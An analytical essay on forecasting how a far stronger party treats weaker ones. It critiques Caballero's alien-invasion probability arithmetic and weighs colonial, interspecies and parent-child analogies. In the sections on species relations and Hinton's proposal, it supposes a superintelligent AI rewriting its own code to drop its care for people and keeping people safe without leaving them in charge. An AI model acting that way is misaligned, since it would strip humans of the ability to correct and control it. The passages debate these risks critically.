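Psychology students often learn that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, tested this by combining earlier studies, 16 of which compared how often people had done something with how often they did it later. The average correlation was 0.39. For things people can do every day or week in stable surroundings, such as wearing a seat belt or going to church, it was 0.59. For things they can do only once or twice a year in changing surroundings, such as giving blood or getting a flu shot, it was 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that past behaviour accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in later behaviour in the first group and 7 per cent in the second.

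Ouellette and Wood attribute the difference to habit. Familiar surroundings trigger habits with little thought, but people have to decide what to do in rare or changing situations. When they predicted acts from both past behaviour and stated intentions, intentions had about five times as much weight as past behaviour for the rarer acts, while past behaviour had more weight for the frequent ones. They could not separate the effect of frequency from that of stability, because the frequent acts usually also took place in stable surroundings. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits*, looked at stability more directly by following students who moved to a new university. The move disrupted the students' habits, and in some cases they then acted on their current intentions.

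These studies followed individuals over weeks or months, and wars are not habits, so the findings may not apply directly to a species' history of aggression. They still give reason for caution about predicting from that history, because meeting a new kind of mind would be rare and unfamiliar. In such situations, the stronger party's present aims are probably a better guide than a count of its past actions.

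A record also mixes different circumstances in proportions that may not recur. Suppose a state attacked its weaker neighbours in 60 per cent of encounters when land was short and in 10 per cent when land was plentiful, and that land was short in nine out of ten encounters. Overall, it attacked in 55 per cent of encounters. If land will be short in only one encounter out of ten from now on, the right forecast is 15 per cent, even though the state is as aggressive as ever. Someone who knows both rates can make this correction, but nobody can make it for circumstances that have never occurred, such as a meeting with a mind that can copy itself.

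### Turning invasions into a probability

Alberto Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, made the most explicit attempt to turn the human record into a number. To estimate the risk of sending messages to other planets, he assumed that alien civilisations would be about as likely to invade as humans will be once they can travel between stars, and then calculated that likelihood for humans.

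1. He counted the invasions each country launched between 1915 and 2022, 158 in all, and worked out each country's share of the total.
2. He multiplied each share by the country's share of world military spending.
3. He added up the results and divided by 195, the number of countries. This gave 0.026 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.028 per cent, as the present probability that humans would invade an inhabited planet.
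4. He reduced the upper limit by 1.15 per cent a year, the rate at which he found that invasions had declined over 50 years. He did this for 259.5 years, when he expects humanity to command enough energy for interstellar travel. This gave 0.0014 per cent.
5. He multiplied that by 15,785, an estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and got 0.22 hostile ones.

Live Science's headline, *4 hostile alien civilizations may lurk in the Milky Way*, is based on a different number, 4.42, which comes from skipping the fourth step. Caballero left that number out of the paper, partly because a civilisation at humanity's present level could not reach anyone.

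The method fails at the first step, because shares always add up to 100 per cent. If every country had invaded twice as often, each country's share would be the same, and so would the final probability. If there had been only one invasion in the whole period, by the United States, which accounts for 38 per cent of military spending, its share of invasions would be 100 per cent. The final probability would then be 38 per cent divided by 195, or 0.19 per cent, which is about seven times the estimate for the actual century with its 158 invasions.

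The calculation measures how far the countries that invade are also the ones that spend on their militaries. Before Caballero divides by 195, his total is about 5 per cent, which is the chance that an invasion and a dollar of military spending, each picked at random, belong to the same country. The United States, with 14 invasions, contributes about two thirds of that total. The fourth step contradicts the first, because a worldwide fall in invasions would not change any country's share of them.

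A usable rate needs a number of events and a period of time. Caballero's 158 invasions in 108 years come to about 1.5 a year. If that rate fell by 1.15 per cent a year for 259.5 years, it would still be about seven invasions a century. This figure is crude too, because it is based on countries invading one another, not on a civilisation crossing space to attack a planet. It also depends heavily on the assumed decline, which extends a 50-year trend for five times as long. In Caballero's own calculation, a decline of 2 per cent a year would give 0.02 hostile civilisations, and no decline would give 4.4.

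Caballero's estimate of the risk from sending one message contains a separate mistake. He assumes 40 billion planets, so the chance that any one of them has a civilisation is about 0.0000395 per cent. He appears to have multiplied this by 0.0014 per cent without converting the percentages to fractions, which gives 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ per cent. The same method would give 2,500 per cent for 50 per cent of 50 per cent, instead of 25 per cent. The correct result from his inputs is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cent, or one chance in 180 billion, which is a hundred times lower than his estimate.

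Caballero compares this risk with that of a planet-killing asteroid, which he expects once in 100 million years, and concludes that invasion is about 100 times less likely. But his published figure is 18 times lower than the asteroid risk, and the corrected one is about 1,800 times lower. He also compares a risk per message with a risk per year. At the corrected figure, the two would be equal if people sent messages to about 1,800 planets every year.

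Caballero's 2025 version, published under the same title in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, seems to correct neither fault. Its abstract describes the same method and still puts the risk two orders of magnitude below that of the asteroid. Caballero also estimates the IQ of an advanced civilisation, applies the correlation between intelligence and aggression in humans, and concludes that the probability of aggression is negligible. This added argument is even weaker than the original. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it is unclear what it would mean for a civilisation to have one. And a link between intelligence and aggression among people who live under the same laws may reflect how those people fare in their society, which is little evidence of how the whole society treats outsiders.

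Taylor (2022), in *Malicious aliens and why Caballero's estimates about them should be rejected*, objects that the estimates depend on questionable hypotheses and leave out important parameters. Caballero acknowledged some of the limits, telling Vice that he had based the paper only on life as we know it and that "we don't know the mind of extraterrestrials". His reference class consists of wars between states of a single species, so better arithmetic would not remove that problem.

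### Colonial contact

People who expect a much stronger party to behave badly usually choose European colonisation as their reference class. Examples include Diamond's remark about explorers and Stephen Hawking's suggestion, in Live Science's *Is Stephen Hawking Right About Hostile Aliens?*, that advanced aliens might be nomads looking for planets to conquer. Colonisation fits better than wars between states in one respect, because the gap in power was often large.

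Peter Turchin, who studies the evolution of societies, accepts that a person's chance of being killed by another human has fallen at least tenfold over the past few thousand years. But he argues in *Aliens* that it fell because people came to cooperate in larger and larger groups, which suppressed fighting among their own members. If he is right, a civilisation could be peaceful at home and still be dangerous to outsiders, so its low murder rate should not reassure them.

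Turchin also thinks that wars between culturally different peoples are more likely to end in atrocities, because the killers can more easily see their victims as less than human. Aliens would not have to dehumanize us, since we would already be a different species. This part of his argument is less secure, because most killers and victims in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 spoke the same language, shared a religion and lived in the same villages. Turchin acknowledges that disease, not violence, did much of the damage in the Americas.

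The choice of colonial history also reflects the perspective of the people who chose it. Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, quote the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that aliens would have colonised the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". Hart's "we" leaves out the people who were colonised. Wright and Oman-Reagan also mention an alternative from the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who compares settling Mars with the first human migrations out of Africa and into the Pacific and the Americas. Many of those migrants settled uninhabited land, so they had nobody to conquer, but they still harmed other species. Polynesians reached New Zealand in about 1300 and hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction within roughly two centuries.

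Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, rejects the colonial comparison and calls colonial expansion "an exception, rather than the rule" in human history. He counts no more than two dozen imperial powers, from Assyria to the United States, against countless city-states in places like Greece, medieval Italy and Mayan Mexico. His count of empires is low, since Turchin (2009) listed more than 60 that covered at least a million square kilometres before 1800. His conclusion also depends on counting governments instead of people. The Roman and Han empires together ruled perhaps half of humanity in the second century.

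A city-state that never built an empire may have been too weak to build one. Athens was a city-state, and when it had an overwhelming advantage over the island of Melos in 416 BC, it killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Strong states that chose not to expand would be better evidence for Ćirković's argument. Ming China is an imperfect candidate. It sent the largest fleets in the world across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433 and founded no overseas colonies, but those fleets fought a war in Sri Lanka, and Ming armies annexed Vietnam in 1407.

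Ćirković admits that his arguments from history are his weakest, but adds that historical arguments for the opposite conclusion are weak too. He has a stronger argument that the disposition to conquer may not last. He expects advanced civilisations to become postbiological, for instance as minds running on computers. If natural selection explains why humans spread and conquered, beings that no longer pass on genes have lost the cause of that behaviour. However, this argument covers only one motive. Postbiological minds might still want energy and materials for other purposes, and if they copied themselves, selection could start again.

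He also points out that astronomers have found no sign of a civilisation spread across a galaxy. This is welcome evidence from outside human history, but it is ambiguous because the sky would look the same if nobody else existed.

### Relations between species

Counting relations between species leads to a much more hopeful forecast. People cooperate with some species, as beekeepers do with bees. They avoid others, such as jellyfish, and ignore most, including nearly all plankton. Even a predator may leave easy prey alone if it gains from doing so. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and rarely attack their young. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of attempts when hunting among the monkeys, compared with 25 per cent elsewhere.

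An optimist can infer that even an AI whose goals conflict with human ones would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to destroy humanity, but it would also make cooperation and avoidance easier. The optimist therefore sees no reason why the proportions of conflict, cooperation and avoidance should change.

The proportions depend on what is counted. Humans ignore almost all living species. But Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo (2018) estimated that livestock make up about 60 per cent of all mammals by weight and wild mammals only 4 per cent, with humans accounting for the rest. People therefore farm about 15 times as much mammal life as remains in the wild. Counting only living species also makes the record look more peaceful, because it leaves out those that died out.

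The claim about ability is even weaker, because having no reason to expect a change is not evidence that there will be none, and the effort required may fall faster for some options than for others. Indifference also becomes more dangerous as the indifferent party grows more powerful. People with bulldozers threaten forest beetles far more than people with stone axes did. The comparison between species is good evidence that a stronger party seldom sets out to destroy a weaker one, but much poorer evidence that the weaker one will survive.

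### Parents and children

Geoffrey Hinton's favourite comparison, a mother and her baby, belongs to a class of relationships in which the stronger party usually protects the weaker one. In August 2025 he called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one, according to Harrison Dupré's *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*. He wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it cares more about people than about itself. In BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, he argues that only such systems could protect people from rogue AI, and calls the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

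A superintelligent AI could rewrite its own code and remove its instinct to care for people. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Hinton responded to this worry at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026. He said that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would have the same reason to keep caring. This is plausible if the AI already cares, but it does not explain how to make it care, and IBTimes UK notes that researchers have no reliable method for doing so.

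In the same talk, Hinton said that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and so give them no rights. He uses the chickens to illustrate what he fears will happen by default, and the mother to illustrate what he wants developers to build. Parents and children would be a suitable reference class for AI only if developers succeeded, so that class cannot be used to predict their success.

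Harrison Dupré objects that many mothers do not bond with their babies at once, and that attachment is often learned over time. This may strengthen Hinton's proposal, since developers might be able to train an attachment that can be learned. A bigger difficulty is that parental care depends on conditions. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, poor parents left huge numbers of newborns at foundling homes, where often more than half died. Most parents also have a biological stake in their children that no AI has in people. And caring parents overrule small children many times a day, so even if the proposal worked, AI might keep people safe without leaving them in charge.

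### Scenarios without probabilities

Baum and colleagues avoid depending on any one class by listing many possible outcomes of contact with aliens. Five are beneficial, including advice on avoiding catastrophe, and fifteen are harmful. These counts depend on how finely the outcomes are divided, so they do not show that harm is three times as likely, and Baum and colleagues warn against that conclusion. Listing viruses and bacteria separately, for example, would add a harmful outcome without making harm more likely.

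The list is more useful for showing what a forecast based on aggression leaves out. Nine of the fifteen harmful scenarios are accidents, such as an introduced disease or a physics experiment that goes wrong. Only three involve selfish aliens, and the other three involve what Baum and colleagues call universalists, who value the same things equally wherever they occur. Universalists who valued lives might still destroy humanity out of moral concern for outsiders, if they could support more lives with Earth's resources or expected humans to threaten other civilisations.

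Baum and colleagues also reason from the apparent absence of aliens. If exponential growth could continue across a galaxy, a civilisation that grew that way would probably have reached Earth already. Surviving civilisations may therefore have learned to live within their resources and have less need of ours. However, a civilisation could expand at the fastest pace it could sustain and consume Earth on the way. This reasoning is speculative, but it does not assume that aliens would behave like Europeans in 1492.

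### Weighting the classes

A forecaster who wants a single estimate has to decide how much weight to give each class of cases. Suppose, using invented rates, that the forecaster thinks the weaker party suffers serious harm in 90 per cent of cases of colonial contact, 10 per cent of relations between species and 5 per cent of relations between parents and children. Because these rates are so far apart, the estimate depends heavily on the weights.

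| Weight on colonial contact | Weight on relations between species | Weight on parents and children | Forecast of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 35% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 16% |

Two people could agree on every fact in the historical record and still make the different forecasts in the last two rows. The best way to narrow that gap is to match cases on the causes of harm, such as the difference in power, what the strong want from the weak, and whether anyone punishes abuses. On those features, Tasmania in the 1820s has more in common with a forest that farmers are clearing than with Tasmania in 1804. But matching on more features leaves fewer cases to compare.

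There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Germany invaded ten countries between 1939 and 1941, but one government made all ten decisions. Colonial cases are also linked, because the powers copied one another, competed for the same territory and carried the same diseases. If every pair of Caballero's 158 invasions had a correlation of 0.1, an average over all 158 would be about as precise as an average over nine independent ones.

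For a forecast about aliens, human history is a single case, because every war and every colony involved the same species. Suppose someone starts with no idea what share of technological species harm the weaker minds they meet, and treats every share as equally likely. Learning that one species did so raises the estimated chance that the next one will from 50 to 67 per cent, but the share could still plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 99 per cent. Another thousand human wars would not narrow that range. An AI trained on human writing is different, because the human record is one of the causes of its behaviour. Researchers can test the AI itself to see how much of that record it acts on.
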